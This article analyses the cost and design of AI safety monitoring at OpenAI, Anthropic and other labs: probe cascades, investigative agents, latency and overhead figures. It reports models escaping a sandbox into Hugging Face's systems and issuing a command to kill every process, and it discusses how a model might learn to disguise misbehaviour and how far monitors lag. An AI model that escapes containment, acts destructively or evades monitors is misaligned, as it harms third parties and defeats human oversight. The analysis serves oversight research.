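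To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. One of those was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on the machine. It did no damage because it timed out, but some users might have rated it more serious. The replays don't reliably reproduce the original behaviour, which makes the improvement hard to measure.

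### The 20% estimate

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of offensive cyber skills escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on their main reinforcement-learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI had not monitored every training run or every use of a model with tools.

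OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider system that followed. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities, and extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

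The system is a cascade in which probes score every token the watched model produces and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each more sophisticated and expensive than the last. The investigators check the model's tool use, any reasoning they can read and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

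OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, and says this varies substantially between workloads. According to Constantin, OpenAI won't bill customers for it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an August interview quoted by Zvi that the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring.

An overhead of 20% is high for a cascade that starts with probes, since probes cost almost nothing. If the probes passed on 5% of the work, reviewing each escalated case would have to cost four times as much as the original task. The later stages may instead read far more than 5%. One full reading by an equally strong model costs about 30% of the original task, as estimated above, so a 20% overhead would cover reading about two-thirds of all transcripts. OpenAI may well be doing some of both. For example, a model could read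 40% of transcripts, and an investigator could spend as much as the original task on another 8%.

The system also works more slowly than a blocking check. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A real breach could run for an hour after the system first detects it. An agent that takes a step every five seconds would take 720 steps in that time, and the long-running model escaped the sandbox in about an hour.

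This delay makes sandboxes and network controls more important, because they limit the damage a model can do before somebody stops it. OpenAI describes monitoring as one of three safeguards, alongside alignment and security measures that limit what a model can access.

### The layers one by one

In October 2026 OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) gave the stages of its internal monitoring names and numbers.

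Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which run on every token. A probe can detect a suspicious pattern but can't explain it or determine whether the user asked for the action.

Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer. Because it reads the text, it can take the user's request into account and dismiss, for example, an alarm about a password that the user told the agent to change.

Layer 2 is an investigative agent. Unlike a plain reviewer, an agent can call tools, so it can presumably look for evidence outside the transcript. For instance, if a model has deleted a folder, an agent could look up who created the folder.

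Layer 3 is an automated investigation. In OpenAI's August description, the investigators use more computing at each stage, so this layer should cost the most per case and run on the fewest cases. People then decide how to respond.

Each extra layer saves staff time but can discard a real problem. If each of the four automated layers passed on 90% of the real problems that reached it, about 66% would reach a person. If each passed on 95%, about 81% would.

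*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that Anthropic's reporting on after-the-fact review includes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks make it through the later filters to human review. OpenAI reported that its monitor caught everything employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. The paper recommends that companies publish the share of attacks that reach a person and the share of model output they monitor in each kind of deployment.

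OpenAI evaluates the layered system by testing the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having people try to defeat the system. Unlike recorded incidents, audits can reveal a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed before, if they include traffic the probes didn't flag.

The company also tries not to give its models an incentive to hide what they are doing. If it trained a model to avoid triggering alarms, the model might learn to disguise its misbehaviour instead of stopping. Alerts would then become rarer and monitoring cheaper, but the risk would stay the same or grow.

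### Astra in customers' hands

OpenAI has extended misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, with a system similar to its internal one. It says this comes "with significant compute cost". The main purpose is to catch the model acting wrongly when no user is malicious. OpenAI says a misaligned model with advanced cyber skills could do serious harm by itself, so the safeguards must detect and contain such actions quickly.

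OpenAI still regards alignment as the main way to prevent this and monitoring as an additional layer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the same held for live traffic, the expensive later layers would process about half as much, though the cost of the probes wouldn't change.

But the drop in flags may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A guard that gets less information from a model's reasoning will raise fewer flags even if the model behaves no better.

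This kind of monitoring is much easier to afford on Astra than on a cheap model. At current list prices, GPT-6.2 Astra would answer the example exchange from the cost section for $0.0360. Twenty percent of that, $0.0072, would more than pay for a one-word check of every exchange by GPT-6.2 Sol, a weaker model. GPT-6 Luna would answer the same exchange for $0.00045, and 20% of that, $0.00009, would pay for a Sol check on fewer than 2% of exchanges. It wouldn't cover having OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open-weight guard read all of them.

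### What Anthropic says it spends

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the company's classifiers account for close to 5% of total inference costs for some models. This is one of the few direct published statements about the cost of guarding public traffic. The classifiers are weaker than the models they protect.

The same month, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported an overhead of about 1% for its final system, on traffic from Claude Opus 4. The two figures don't necessarily conflict. The earlier cascade of two classifiers, without a probe, has an overhead of about 6%, calculated from the paper's figures, so Amodei may have been describing a system like that. The difference could also come from the model being guarded. Sonnet 4.5 cost a fifth as much per token as Opus 4, so a guard that adds 1% to the cost of Opus would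 add about 5% to Sonnet's.

The effect is stronger on the cheapest models. The second-stage classifier in the final system is a version of Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic chose because it was small and cheap, but it costs ten times as much per token as Haiku 5.5 does now. If the classifier read 5.5% of Haiku 5.5's example exchanges at list price, it would add about 30% to the bill.

When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down, according to Constantin. That statement was about the pace of training, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic spends on monitoring its own agents.

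### Which models get which guards

Both companies match their guards to the harm a model could do if misused. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 under a lighter safety standard than the one it applied to Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, because its tests found that the small model posed only limited risks related to weapons of mass destruction. The Fable models, at the top of the range, are subject to the 30-day retention rule and have classifiers for biology and cybersecurity.

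A cheap model can still pose a high risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the cheapest model, Luna. OpenAI treats all three as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. It adapts the safeguards to each model's capability profile, so they can differ between models.

The August rule on training applies only to models at least as capable as Sol, which presumably excludes Terra and Luna. But small models improve quickly, and a future version of Luna could reach that level at a small fraction of Sol's price. If OpenAI kept the rule and the same guards, the overhead on that model would be far above 20%.

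### Google, Meta and Alibaba

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. Their experiments, described earlier, compare the guards' costs only with one another, so they don't show how much guarding adds to the cost of running Gemini. That would also depend on how much of Gemini's traffic the guards read.

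Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are open-weight language models that other developers can use as guards. Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and one version checks an answer token by token while the deployed model is writing it. But releasing a guard doesn't commit a company to running it on its own chatbot or reveal what the company spends.

Even less is public about internal agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* lists only Anthropic and OpenAI as known, at the time, to have published anything about after-the-fact monitoring.

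### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The table lists the main systems. The 30% figure is estimated above from Anthropic's list prices, and the rest come from the companies.

| System | What it watches | Is the guard stronger? | Coverage | Timing | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, October 2025 | Public text, images and video | Better at applying policies, perhaps not in general | In biology and self-harm, cases that small classifiers select | During generation or in the background | Up to 16% of total compute in some launches |
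| OpenAI's internal review, March 2026 | Staff's coding agents | As strong as the best agents, stronger than the rest | 99.9% of traffic | After the session | Perhaps 30% of the agents' running cost |
| OpenAI's layered system, August 2026 | Training and evaluations with tools at Sol's level or above, and all Astra tool use | Probes are weaker, later layers vary | Probes on every token, investigators on escalated cases | Alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing | Roughly 20% of the inference compute it watches |
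| Anthropic's classifiers, January 2026 | Public traffic on protected models | No | Varies by model | Before or during the answer | Close to 5% of total inference costs on some models |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, January 2026 | Public traffic | No | Probe on everything, classifier on about 5.5% | During the answer | About 1% of the cost of running Opus 4 |

The percentages in the last column may be shares of different totals, so they don't show that OpenAI spends four times as much on guarding as Anthropic. Suppose a company spends $100 million on inference, $100 million on training, and another $6 million to monitor $30 million of the inference. It could truthfully report an overhead of 20% of the inference it monitors or 6% of all the inference it runs. If it included monitoring in its budget, the same $6 million would be 5.7% of its inference budget or 2.9% of its total computing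 budget.

The 16% figure is especially hard to interpret. If "total compute" means the deployed model plus the guard, the guard uses 19% as much compute as the deployed model, very close to the August figure. If the total includes other work, such as a second safety system, the guard uses more than 19% as much. The 16% is also the highest figure from several launches, whereas the 20% is a current estimate across widely varying workloads.

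A reinforcement learning run uses some of its computing for inference, to generate attempts, and some to update the model afterwards. If inference takes half of the computing, a 20% overhead on it adds only 10% to the cost of the run.

### How far budgets explain the designs

The labs only sometimes explain how cost affected their designs. OpenAI says it puts small classifiers in front of Safety Reasoner because Safety Reasoner is slow and expensive. Anthropic developed *Constitutional Classifiers++* largely to reduce the computing cost and needless refusals of its earlier system.

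OpenAI describes the order of the stages in the August system and says that they need meaningful compute, but it doesn't say that cost determined the order. It seems safe to infer that it did, because running an investigative agent on every transcript could cost as much as the work itself. Probes are the only guards in the system that can run on every token at negligible cost.

OpenAI says it concentrates on internal agents and training runs because of risk, since these models combine advanced capabilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. Cost probably made the decision easier, because the agents are already expensive to run and produce much less traffic than ChatGPT. A review that adds about 30% to the cost of such an agent would make a Haiku 5.5 agent more than ten times as expensive.

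The choice to guard cheap public models more lightly is the hardest to explain. Both companies say they match safeguards to capability, but less capable models are usually also cheaper, so a company that cared only about risk would often choose the same guards as one that cared only about cost. OpenAI put Luna in the same risk category as Sol, which suggests that capability matters in its own right, because a company looking only at cost would have had good reason to put Luna in a lower one.

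Claude Code's auto mode is the clearest exception to the pattern, because by default Sonnet 5 can check an agent running on Haiku 5.5. Anthropic charges 20 times as much per token for Sonnet 5.5, the current Sonnet model, as for Haiku 5.5, but the guard skips routine actions and usually writes a single token. The actions it checks include shell commands that could destroy a customer's work, which can do just as much damage when a cheap model issues them.
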